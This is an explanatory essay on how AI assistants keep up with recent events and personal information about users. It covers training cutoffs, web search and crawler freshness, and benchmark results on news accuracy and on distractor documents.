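# Up-to-date and personal knowledge in AI assistants: what is required, what stands in the way, and whether it will be solved soon

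## Why would a near-human assistant need current and personal knowledge?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks for a person, mostly through a chat window and increasingly inside that person's mail, calendar and other apps. It is built on a large language model, a statistical system that produces text piece by piece. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, the best-known assistant, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). A near-human assistant would be a more capable AI system, one that could do most of what a competent human assistant does for one person at a computer, over months, with a similar need for supervision. Human assistants follow what is going on in the world and know their employer, and a language model on its own does neither.

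A human assistant asked to "move my dinner if the train strike goes ahead" needs recent public information, including whether the union has confirmed the strike or called it off, which lines and hours it covers, and whether the restaurant has a table on Thursday. The assistant also has to know private details, such as which dinner the employer means, who else is coming, whether any of them travel by train, and whether "move" means another night or a restaurant within walking distance. It helps to know that one guest flies home on Friday. Most of this isn't written down in one place. *P-ContextBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems handle personal information, starts from the same observation that the relevant facts are scattered over app logs, that people often reveal them through behaviour without stating them, and that they change.

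### What a language model lacks on its own

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a function that takes in a string of tokens and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine that function. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, first on a very large body of text and then on examples of good answers. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and every user gets the same ones.

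The union called the strike after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, so the strike is missing from the weights. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), a GPT model without access to recent information answered the query "ricky hatton cause of death" by stating that the boxer was alive. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots answered 89–97% of news questions correctly with web search and 51–61% without it, though some of the correct answers without search may have been lucky guesses.

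The dinner is missing for another reason. It never appeared in any public text, so a later cutoff would not help, and neither would a cleverer model. *LUNAR* (2026) tests models on logs of what users have done in their apps. Without the logs, models could not personalise their answers in any meaningful way, however capable they were in general. (With the logs nearly all improved. The exception was a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 1.81 either way, so a model also needs some minimum ability to make use of what it reads.)

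Missing facts can still reach the model through its context window, the text it can take into account at once. An online essay, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, equates a window of 128,000 tokens with a 300-page book, and some windows now hold more than a million tokens. Retrieval software finds the strike notice on the web and the dinner in the calendar, and puts both in the window before the model answers. Reading this text doesn't change the model's weights, so the text is lost when the conversation ends unless another program has saved it. The essay compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones, and manage with diaries and whiteboards.

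*Learning to Remember*, a survey of the field by Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a memory from a large context window or a good search tool because a memory needs rules for what to store, when to update it, how to settle conflicts and what to delete. If Ben replaces Anna on the guest list, a search through old messages may well return both names.

### Three meanings of "real-time"

People who ask for an assistant with "real-time" knowledge may want recent information, a fast response, or continuous sight and sound. An assistant can have one of these without the others. A voice assistant can reply in half a second using last year's timetable, and a briefing that takes ten minutes to prepare can be fully up to date. To watch a departure board through a phone camera, an assistant needs continuous sight. Tests of AI systems also assess the three separately. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*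 (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of that year, as much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics but slower at some tasks with sound, images or a computer screen.

How up to date an assistant's information must be depends on the fact. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) asked people to judge when an assistant should look something up again. Its instructions contrast stock prices, which may go stale within seconds, with the list of United Nations members, which might need checking once a year. A strike notice falls in between and can lapse in an afternoon, so for the dinner, the assistant has to check again before it acts.

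### Four levels of "solved"

Claims that AI "has" or "will soon have" current and personal knowledge can mean different things. Most fit one of four levels, and an outsider could test whether an assistant has reached each level.

1. Looking up current public facts. Over several weeks, ask about things that changed in the past day, mixed with things that people expected to change and that did not. The assistant passes if it is right as often as a careful person with a search engine. If the union suspends the strike at three o'clock, the answer at four has to reflect it.
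2. Recalling facts about a user. Tell the assistant once that a friend cannot eat shellfish, and correct her address a month later. After three months, ask about both in a new conversation. It should give the allergy and the new address, and it should admit that it has no record of her birthday if nobody ever mentioned it.
3. Applying those facts with judgement. Make ordinary requests that do not point to any stored fact. Users who compare answers blind should prefer the assistant's to those of the same model without personal facts. The shellfish should come up for the restaurant booking and stay out of the tax return.
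4. Learning on the job. Let one copy of the assistant work for a person for three months, then give it and a fresh copy the same new tasks and the same documents. The experienced copy should need clearly fewer corrections, including on tasks for which it has no ready-made note.

The exact pass marks are debatable, and an assistant doesn't have to reach the levels in order. It could learn how a firm writes its reports while still getting the news wrong. But success at one level is poor evidence of success at the next. Recall and judgement are especially easy to confuse. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) gave people and language models the same facts about a user and the same request, and asked which facts should affect the answer. The models picked 20–40% more facts than the people did. Such a system can remember every fact about a user correctly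 and still bring up some that aren't relevant to the request.

### Are these really requirements?

Using a near-human assistant without current or personal knowledge would be like employing a different brilliant stranger each morning, one who has read widely but nothing since last year and has no notes from previous days. To have a dinner moved, the employer would have to look up any strike that might affect it, list the guests and check which evenings are free. That is more work than writing to the restaurant. The employer would also have to realise which facts matter, such as a flight on Friday that an assistant who knew about it would mention unasked.

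A near-human assistant needs this knowledge partly by definition, since it has to serve one person over months without extra supervision. Stronger evidence comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), an independent attempt to list the abilities that make up human-level intelligence. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of the human mind that psychologists built from a century of test results, and gives each ability ten points out of a hundred. One of the ten is long-term memory storage, which includes remembering a grocery list (level 2), applying a user's preferences unprompted (level 3) and formatting a balance sheet to a standard that came up earlier in the week (approaching level 4).

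GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 in total and GPT-5 scored 57. Memory storage was the only one of the ten abilities on which both scored zero. Because the abilities are weighted equally, a system with no memory at all could still score 90, which hides how much memory matters. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that such a system would have a form of amnesia, and Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that anyone should call it generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the same scores with averages that fall sharply when one part is near zero. This lowers GPT-5's score for working memory, which is uneven across text, sound and images, from 43.8 out of 100 to 1.9, while its memory-storage score remains zero whichever formula is used.

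No official rescoring seems to have followed, and in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave figures only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Two commentaries give opinions of later models but do not measure them on the ten-part scale. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expects GPT-5.4 to do better, above all on memory, when it runs inside software that supplies it with tools and files. The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, is less impressed by a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Forrester says the model learns within a session but that the learning ends with the session, and that today's models do not adapt to a user's preferences over months.

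The definition hardly supports the requirement for current knowledge, since current affairs appear only as one kind of question under "culture", which is worth two points in total. It does support the requirement for personal knowledge, but how strongly depends on what counts as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues treat long context windows and external search as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a missing ability. They say they are measuring cognitive abilities, not economic usefulness. An employer who wants the grocery list read back will not care whether it came from the weights or from a file. Hendrycks and colleagues also object that such workarounds are inefficient and break down when a task builds on days or weeks of context. If that is right, notes will be enough for level 2 but perhaps not beyond it, which is close to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument about learning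 on the job.

### How many requests need either kind of knowledge?

The argument against requiring current and personal knowledge is that much useful work needs neither. A proof or a translation does not depend on recent news or on who wants it, and users can type in personal details when they matter.

Usage data partly support this. Chatterji and colleagues used software to sort a sample of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic. By mid-2025, practical guidance made up about 29% of use, and seeking information and writing about 24% each. In their scheme, guidance is tailored to the user, like a training plan for a runner, while information should be the same for everyone, like the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. Together these two topics make up 53% of use, but that is a generous estimate of the requests that need personal or current facts, because seeking information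 includes recipes and guidance includes tutoring, which alone accounts for about 10% of all messages. Two thirds of writing requests are for changes to text the user has supplied. Together with tutoring, programming and calculation, these make up roughly a third of all messages, and they look like work a capable assistant could do without personal or current knowledge, though it would tutor better if it remembered the user's past mistakes.

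The same three topics still led in OpenAI's August 2026 figures. Those figures cover only individual accounts, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* cautions that they probably understate business and technical use. The mix also varies with the sample. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), practical guidance accounts for under 15% of conversations.

Another approach is to count how often assistants search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected conversations donated by 613 people. ChatGPT searched in 42,273 of 690,754 turns, or 6%, and Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in under 3%, with both rates rising over time. But these rates don't measure need reliably. In a test of several models on the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. With search off, average factual accuracy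 on GPT's 140 prompts fell from 3.50 to 2.81 out of 5, so those searches helped. On Claude's 825, it rose slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41, which suggests that many of those searches were unnecessary. Even useful searches don't always show a need for current information, since some may be for obscure old facts.

There is less evidence about the need for personal knowledge. A second paper titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) covers 202,590 conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Conversations in which people attach something personal to a concrete request grew over three years to a fifth or more of use. This could suggest that personal facts matter to these users, but also that typing them in works well enough that they keep doing it. In the result that most weakens the case for personal knowledge, Zhang and colleagues found that people judged personalised answers no better than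 generic ones in 54.6% of cases. But for the part of the study that tested relevance, they took requests from a general collection and paired them with users who had not written them. Few of those requests can have been about personal matters, such as someone's own dinner, where a generic answer is useless.

The shares are also an imperfect guide to need, because people ask for what they think they can get. The share of ChatGPT messages that involve images and other media rose from 2% to over 7% in the year to July 2025, with a spike just after OpenAI released a better image generator. Errands like the dinner may be rare in the logs because few people yet trust an assistant with them. And even if only one request in ten needed a recent or private fact, the user often couldn't tell beforehand which one, and would have to check all ten.

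## How does an assistant find out what happened after its training ended?

An assistant can get newer information in three ways. Its developer can train a new model on more recent text, the assistant can search the web when someone asks a question, or it can query a live source such as a weather service or a railway's timetable system. Information from training is months old, search results are usually hours or minutes old, and data from a good live source can be seconds old.

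### Retraining on newer data

Developers need time to train and then test a model, so every model is out of date when it is released. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page for developers, gives June 2026 as the model's cutoff and 1 September as its release date. For the previous version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a January cutoff and a 9 June release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives March 2026 as that model's cutoff, and Google released the model on 13 August. The gaps below run from the last day of the cutoff month, so they are the shortest possible.

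| Model | Training data ends | Released | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 129 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | March 2026 | 13 August 2026 | 135 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 63 days |

The gap then grows for as long as people use the model. Anthropic has undertaken not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, when its training data will be 14 months old. Moving to the newest version may not bring more recent knowledge. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 69.9% on one test of software engineering, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1, but Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same training cutoff, June 2026, for the new version. Cutoffs also differ between models offered at the same time. When Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic was still offering Sonnet 5, a cheaper model with a cutoff in January. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives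 a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for the company's most capable model, which by early October had missed more than five months of news.

These cutoff dates don't apply equally to every subject. Google DeepMind warns that Gemini 3.7 Flash's knowledge of some fields may end in January 2025, more than 18 months before its release. That is the cutoff for the wider Gemini 3 family, so Google probably added newer material to an existing model and covered some subjects better than others.

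Faster retraining would shorten the lag, but if a union suspended a strike at three in the afternoon, even a model retrained every night would lack that news for hours. Newer training data still help, because a model trained on reports of the dispute can write a better search query and is more likely to detect that a page describes last year's strike.

### Querying live sources

The owners of many fast-changing facts publish them in a form that software can read. To connect such a source, a developer describes a function to the model, such as one that takes a station and a time and returns the departures. When the model needs that information, it writes the function's name and inputs. Ordinary software then runs the query and places the result in the context window. Since March 2026, Google has let developers combine such functions with its own tools, such as search, in a single request.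 Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list Google Maps and several competing web search services among the sources that its Gemini 4 Neon model can use.

For the dinner, one query could show which trains will run on Thursday and another whether the restaurant has a table. Both answers come directly from the owner's system, not from an old copy. But a query with the wrong station or date returns accurate data about the wrong trains. The owner's data may also lag behind the news. If the railway loads its strike timetable only the evening before, a query on Tuesday will show a normal service. A timetable also can't show that talks are still going on. The assistant has to search the web for that, and for everything else that nobody has built a connection to.

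### Deciding whether to search

The model first has to decide whether the answer in its weights is still good enough. That depends on the age of the training data and how often the fact changes. *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina's study of how to keep copies of web pages current, treats changes as random events with a fixed average rate. If a fact changes r times a year on average, the chance that it has changed at least once after t years is 1 − e^(−rt). Five months after the cutoff, the chance that a fact is out of date is 10% if it changes about once every four years, 34% if it changes about once a year, and 99% if it changes about once a month.

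A model has no table of such rates and must estimate them from the question. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) tested how well models do this. They sorted 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, from "within an hour" to "not expected to change". For 1,121 of the questions, the pace depends on the circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table may change within hours during the Games and not at all between them. Similarly, a train strike may go weeks without an announcement and then have three in a day.

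Six openly available models had to pick the class from the question alone. The best, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, picked the right class for 52% of questions and came within one class for 79%. Random guessing would be right for 8%. In a harder test, Gemma was given the same question with two different descriptions of the situation, each calling for a different class. It was right 47% of the time for one description and 45% for the other, but right for both only 15% of the time. If its two answers were independent, both would be right about 21% of the time, so the model seems to have tended to pick the same class whatever the situation.

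These results probably understate what the best assistants can do, since the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. The answer key also came from a language model, Llama 3.3, and when six graduate students checked 240 of its labels, their majority verdict matched 76% of them. Some of the Gemma answers marked wrong may therefore be reasonable differences of opinion.

If the model treats a fast-changing fact as stable, the user gets an outdated answer with no sign that anything is wrong. The opposite mistake adds a few seconds and the price of a search. That is a good reason to search when in doubt, but developers evidently differ on when a model should search, given the sixfold gap in search rates between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-chat.

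### Writing the query

"Move my dinner if the train strike goes ahead" would make a poor search query because it doesn't specify the railway, region or date. The assistant has to take these from the calendar or the earlier conversation. It may also need several queries, such as one for the strike and another for the lines that will still run.

A badly written search query can determine which answer the model finds. If a user asks whether Thursday's rail strike is going ahead and the model adds the year in which its training data ended, it will find last year's strike. If it searches for "rail strike goes ahead Thursday", the search engine will favour pages containing those words over a notice headed "industrial action suspended". A careful person would search both for news that the strike is going ahead and for news that it has been called off.

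### How old is the index?

A search engine answers queries using copies of web pages that programs called crawlers have already collected, and an index that records which words and topics occur on which page. Cho and Garcia-Molina point out that websites often change without telling anyone who holds a copy, so the crawler has to keep coming back. Between visits, the copy can go out of date.

How much of the time this happens depends on two numbers, the average rate r at which the page changes and the interval T between visits. At a time t after a visit, the copy is still current with probability e^(−rt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT), the formula that Cho and Garcia-Molina derive for a crawler that visits pages at regular intervals. The share of time during which the copy is out of date is what remains:

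1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

The share of time a copy is out of date depends only on rT, the average number of changes between two visits. If a page changes once a day on average and the crawler visits once a day, rT is 1 and the copy is out of date about 37% of the time, because the changes come at random moments, some of them just after the crawler has left. With hourly visits, rT falls to 1/24 and the share to about 2%.

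| The page changes on average | Weekly visits | Daily visits | Hourly visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| once a week | 37% | 7% | 0.3% |
| once a day | 86% | 37% | 2% |
| once an hour | 99% | 96% | 37% |

Regular visits matter too. If the crawler picks pages at random, with the same average of one visit a day, the 37% becomes 50%.

No crawler can visit every page every hour, and Cho and Garcia-Molina show that visiting pages in proportion to how often they change can make the whole collection less current than visiting them all equally often. Suppose one page changes daily and another hourly, and the crawler can make two visits a day in total. If it visits each page once, the copies are current 34% of the time on average. If it divides its visits in proportion to the rates of change, the figure drops to 8%, because nearly all the visits go to a page that is out of date again within the hour. Giving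 both visits to the slower page does best, at 39%. A schedule that maximizes average freshness would therefore neglect the fast-changing pages needed to answer a question about this afternoon. Search engines can correct for this by giving extra weight to pages that many people need, such as news sites.

The formula is a simplification. It treats any difference as a change, so a new advertisement counts as much as a cancelled strike. Changes also cluster in time. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental Web Crawler* mentions earlier research in which most web pages changed during American working hours, from Monday to Friday. Changes to news pages cluster even more. A page about the strike may change once a day for weeks, then once an hour on the day of the talks. If the crawler visits hourly, its copy will be out of date 2% of the time during those weeks and 37% of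 the time on that day. The formula also covers only pages the crawler already knows about. The crawler has to discover a new page before it can copy it, and it may never get new pages from a publisher that blocks crawlers.

An assistant may also get outdated information because its search system reuses stored results. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system at the delivery company DoorDash that sits between language models and several search engines. It stores search results and reuses them when the same query or a similar one comes in. When the team ran the same 500 queries twice, the second run took 99.4% of its results from this store, and the average response time fell from 4.6 to 1.5 seconds. To keep the results from getting too old, the system gives each one an expiry time, which is short for queries about recent events.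 But that time is counted from when the system saves the result, and the copy in the search engine's index may already be hours old by then. Reusing results for similar queries also risks answering a question about Friday's strike with results about Thursday's.

### From search results to an answer

The search engine ranks the pages it finds, and the assistant takes the first few. An old article that many other sites link to can rank above a notice from an hour ago. If the notice is in twelfth place and the assistant takes ten results, it won't get the notice. Aboah Boateng and colleagues found that answers improved sharply as they raised the number of results from two to between four and six, and hardly at all beyond that. But they tested questions with stable answers. Taking more results could help with breaking news, where the newest page may not have risen in the ranking yet.

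Next the assistant reads what it has found. In the DoorDash system, the model gets short extracts, each with the address of its source. An extract can leave out the sentence that matters. For instance, it may show the announcement of the strike but cut off the update below it. Opening the page avoids this. It also avoids the problem of an outdated index, as long as the page was among the results and the assistant fetches a fresh copy. But when the assistant uses full pages, software may lose the layout of a timetable, or the model may mistake the date at the top of the page for the date of the strike.

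By now the assistant may have a morning article reporting that the strike is expected to go ahead, an afternoon notice suspending it and a railway page still advising against travel, along with whatever the weights contain about the union and its earlier disputes. Counting pages is a poor way to decide between them, because ten morning articles don't outweigh one afternoon notice and may all repeat the same agency report. The newest page isn't always right, since a site can republish an old story under a new date. For a fast-changing fact, the assistant should normally prefer the latest statement from whoever controls the outcome, here the union. For a stable fact, one recent page that contradicts the weights and most other pages is more likely to be wrong. The assistant therefore needs its estimate of how fast the answer changes again, and if it misjudged this when deciding whether to search,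 it may well misjudge it here too.

In the last step, the assistant writes the answer and cites its sources. A cited page may not support the sentence next to it. Even if it does, it may be six hours old, so an answer about a strike should give the time of the information as well as the link.

The form of the answer matters when another program has to act on it, as with a booking that should change only if the strike goes ahead. Aboah Boateng and colleagues asked models to give only the final answer, but models using their own developer's built-in search features sometimes gave explanations instead. In one run with Claude Sonnet 4, 78% of answers began with words like "Based on the search results". Many of these contained the right answer, but a program that expects a plain yes or no could not have read them. The built-in features did do better than DoorDash's system on questions about recent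 facts, perhaps because their indexes were fresher.

### Watching for events

A good human assistant would also pass on news without being asked, such as that a strike has been called off. An AI assistant needs more than better search to do this, because a language model does not run between requests. Another program has to store what to watch for, start the model at the right times, record what the user has already been told, and stop when the user no longer needs updates.

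If a source sends out updates, as airlines do with flight delays, the program can wait for them. Otherwise it has to check repeatedly. If it checks every hour, the assistant will learn of an event half an hour late on average, plus any delay in the search index. A week of hourly checks for one dinner takes 168 searches, which someone has to pay for, and nearly all of them will find nothing new. A sensible program would check once a day at first and more often as Thursday approaches or when talks begin, but this again requires a good estimate of how fast the situation is changing.

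Repeated checking also makes accuracy more important. If the assistant wrongly concludes in 1% of its checks that the strike is off, that may be tolerable for someone who asks once. But over 168 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 82% if the errors are independent. The assistant can confirm a finding with a second source before it alerts anyone, though this delays the warning.

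Consumer products have mostly offered simpler versions of this. Google Alerts, which dates from 2003, sends an email when new search results match a phrase. In January 2025 OpenAI added scheduled tasks to ChatGPT, which run a stored request at set times, and Google gave its Gemini assistant a similar feature that June. Pulse, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, does research overnight and presents updates in the morning, based on the user's past conversations and, with permission, their mail and calendar. It can include subjects the user didn't ask about that day. But at launch it delivered updates once a day, so if a strike were suspended in the afternoon, Pulse wouldn't report it until the next morning.

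In May 2026 Google added webhooks, messages that one program sends to another as soon as something happens, so developers don't have to keep checking whether a long-running job has finished. But these messages cover jobs on Google's own computers, not outside events such as a notice from a union. An assistant still has to check for most outside events itself, and if it checks too rarely or misses the notice, the user sees no sign on the screen that anything has gone wrong.

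## How often are assistants right about recent events?

A test of current knowledge needs questions that a model can't answer from its training data, and such questions don't stay usable for long. Once a model has trained on text from the period they cover, it may answer correctly without searching, so its score no longer measures how well it searches. Several well-known tests now have this problem.

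### Old questions and new ones

FreshQA has 600 questions of the kind "Who won the most recent Super Bowl?", and SealQA is a harder set that experts wrote to make leading models fail. In both, the questions stay the same while the answers change, often slowly and predictably. In *LIVENEWSBENCH*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) tested models without internet access on FreshQA and on SealQA-Hard, a subset of SealQA. Google's Gemini 3 Pro still answered 74.3% of FreshQA and 46.5% of SealQA-Hard correctly. It scored 46.8% even on the FreshQA questions classed as fast-changing, but 20.5% on new questions that the team wrote from recent news. A system could therefore reach 75% on FreshQA with a search tool that contributes almost nothing.

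Much of the remaining 20.5% seems to come from educated guessing. One new question was which US agency had carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock. Many leading models correctly named the CIA, presumably because of its long history of covert operations abroad.

The new questions form a test called LiveNewsBench, which the team produces mostly with software. The software takes events from Wikipedia's daily list of world events and searches about 100 news outlets for reports on each one, finding around five articles per event. GPT-5.1 then writes a question that must require facts from more than one of the articles and have one short answer that will not change later. The model then answers the question again from the articles, and the software drops the question if the two answers differ. For the main test set, a person checked the remaining questions, rejected about 15% and stopped at 200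 questions, all about events in November and December 2025. The team has promised new questions every quarter.

In the standard test, a model could make up to five searches and open up to five pages for each question. These are some of the results.

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% |
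| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 27.0% |

The best models answered about four in five questions correctly, and most of that accuracy came from search. With only 200 questions, a gap of two or three points between models means little. The low scores come more from errors in using the search tool than from misunderstanding the news. Kimi K2 Thinking formatted its search or page requests incorrectly in 44% of cases, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

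All these models used the same search software, which the researchers had built. With their developers' own search services, GPT-5.2 rose from 74% to 90%, the highest score in the study, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82% to 40%. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan couldn't see enough of how these services work to explain the changes. Scores also changed with the number of searches allowed. Most models improved between one search and three, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 82% with five searches to 67% with seven. So an accuracy figure for "Claude" or "GPT" doesn't mean much without a description of the search system.

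LiveNewsBench is easier than following today's news in that its events are weeks old, many outlets have covered them, and the team left out questions whose answers might still change, such as those about an unresolved strike. But each question needs several articles, which makes the test harder and may be why its scores are mostly lower than the 89–97% in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. The filtering may also help OpenAI's models slightly, because the team kept only questions that GPT-5.1 answered the same way twice.

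### Does it matter whose search engine it is?

Aboah Boateng and colleagues at DoorDash compared the search features that developers build into their models with outside search providers. They tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 500 questions from FreshQA and 1,000 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions whose answers don't change. The figures are averages over the five models.

| Search used | SimpleQA | FreshQA |
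|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 56.4% |
| Built-in | 87.7% | 72.6% |
| BrightData (outside provider) | 86.1% | 68.0% |
| Serper (outside provider) | 83.3% | 67.3% |

On stable facts, the better outside provider almost matched built-in search. On FreshQA, built-in search beat the better outside provider with all five models, by about two to seven points. This may be because built-in search uses fresher indexes, but Aboah Boateng and colleagues could not inspect the built-in systems to check.

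Built-in search closed 82% of the gap between the no-search score and a perfect score on SimpleQA, but only 37% of that gap on FreshQA. An assistant can therefore be very good at looking things up in general but mediocre when the facts change.

### Failures after the right page has turned up

Models may get changing facts wrong because they don't find the right page, or because they find it but rely on a different one. To separate these causes, *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models with live web search on 144 questions with fast-changing answers, drawn from the FreshQA, SealQA and InfoDeepSeek question sets.

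With search, GPT-5.4 scored 70.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 49.3%. Without search, they scored 48.6%, 34.0% and 26.4%. All of these scores are from a high reasoning setting, in which the model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. At its lower setting, GPT-5.4 scored only 44.4% with search, which is worse than it did without search at the high setting. Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well at both settings.

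For each wrong answer, the researchers checked whether the search results had contained the necessary information. They then reran the model with only the correct pages. If it failed again, it had misread or misunderstood the evidence. If it succeeded, they ran it once more with the correct pages mixed in among the other search results, and a failure at this stage meant that the other results must have distracted it.

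The main problem was weighing the evidence. Of the GPT-5.4 failures reviewed, 88.9% involved an error after the search, 27.8% involved a poor query or a search that didn't return the right page, and some involved both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 100% and 23.1%. In most cases, conflicting pages had distracted the model, although misreadings became more common as the questions got harder.

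These shares rest on few cases, apparently 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, judging by the published percentages and significance tests. Those are about half of the answers that counted as wrong. Hu and colleagues also found that some of the answer keys were faulty, mostly because the facts had since changed, but they left these errors in the headline scores. If faulty keys explain many of the other answers marked wrong, the models' true accuracy is well above 70% and 65%.

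Good search still matters. When the team replaced OpenAI's own search with an outside provider, Tavily, GPT-5.4's score fell from 70.1% to 41.0%, and with DuckDuckGo it fell to 36.1%. Both scores are below the 48.6% it got from memory. GPT-5.4's training data runs to the end of August 2025, and 91 of the 144 questions ask about the state of the world in 2025, so poor search results probably led it to wrong answers on many questions it could have answered correctly from memory. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which could answer far fewer questions from memory, improved with every search engine. These results suggest that search is not a solved problem, and that weighing evidence becomes the bottleneck only once search is good, as it is in the leading products.

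### What throws a model off

Live search results change from day to day, so the team also built a controlled test, TREKBENCH-CTRL, with the same 144 questions and a fixed set of documents for each. The set always includes the correct documents, and only the other documents vary. The model can't search for more.

In a case like the train strike, the mildest distractor would be an outdated page, such as this morning's report that the strike is going ahead. A second kind is a page about a similar event, perhaps a newer notice about a strike on a different railway. The other two kinds are deliberately misleading. One is an old article with a new date, and the other is a copy of the correct page with a detail changed, so that the union appears to have suspended Friday's strike instead of Thursday's.

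| Documents given to the model | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ones only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| With outdated pages and near misses | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| With misleading pages too, web addresses visible | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| The same, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

GPT-5.4-mini missed 29% of the questions even when it was given only the correct documents. Some of these misses must come from the faulty answer keys, which the team reused, so the drop in accuracy from row to row is more informative than the accuracy in any one row.

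Outdated pages lowered accuracy fairly little. A model can often handle them by choosing the newest document, and Hu and colleagues point out that this shortcut got nearly everything right in two earlier tests of this kind. The shortcut doesn't work for near misses, because many of them are newer than the correct page. The kind of distractor seems to matter more than the number of documents, which was similar in all the conditions. In a separate check on 64 questions, GPT-5.4-mini did about as well with 20 outdated pages as with five.

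The last two rows are a stress test in which up to half of the distractors are deliberately misleading, far more than an ordinary search is likely to return. The results show that the models rely on web addresses and dates. The misleading pages had absurd addresses such as "totally-real-news.info", and hiding the addresses lowered each model's accuracy by between six and nine points. When the team swapped addresses between correct and misleading pages without changing the text, accuracy dropped by 23.6 points. Swapping the dates on correct and outdated pages lowered it by 7.3 points. A forger who can imitate a respectable address and a recent date is therefore more likely to mislead an assistant, even without hiding instructions to it in the page, which is a separate danger.

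The models can judge evidence better than they do by default. When the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini pick out the relevant and reliable documents before answering from them, its score rose from 43.1% to 57.6% with addresses visible, and from 34.0% to 43.1% with addresses hidden. But with only outdated pages and near misses, the extra step lowered its score from 55.6% to 52.8%. None of the methods they tried restored a model's score to what it was with only the correct documents.

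The three models in this test are fairly small. Hu and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because a full run could cost nearly $900 per model. These larger models would probably do better, though their errors in the live test suggest they have the same weakness. The test also didn't include questions about facts that change by the minute.

### What journalists found in everyday products

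Benchmark questions have short answers that software can mark, but people who ask an assistant about the news get several paragraphs, which can have the main fact right and still mislead. The largest study of such answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

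They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. The widely quoted 45% figure includes problems other than factual errors. The most common significant problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. Some made claims that the cited page did not support, and others gave no source. Gemini accounted for much of this, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Significant problems with accuracy, including altered or invented quotations, affected 20% of answers overall and between 18% and 22% for each assistant. The 20% figure is a better measure than the 45% figure of how often assistants get recent events wrong.

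Some of the errors were the kind that search should prevent. Pope Francis died in April 2025, and by late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini had each told at least one broadcaster that he was still pope. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of the earthquake in Myanmar, which kept rising after the first reports, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%.

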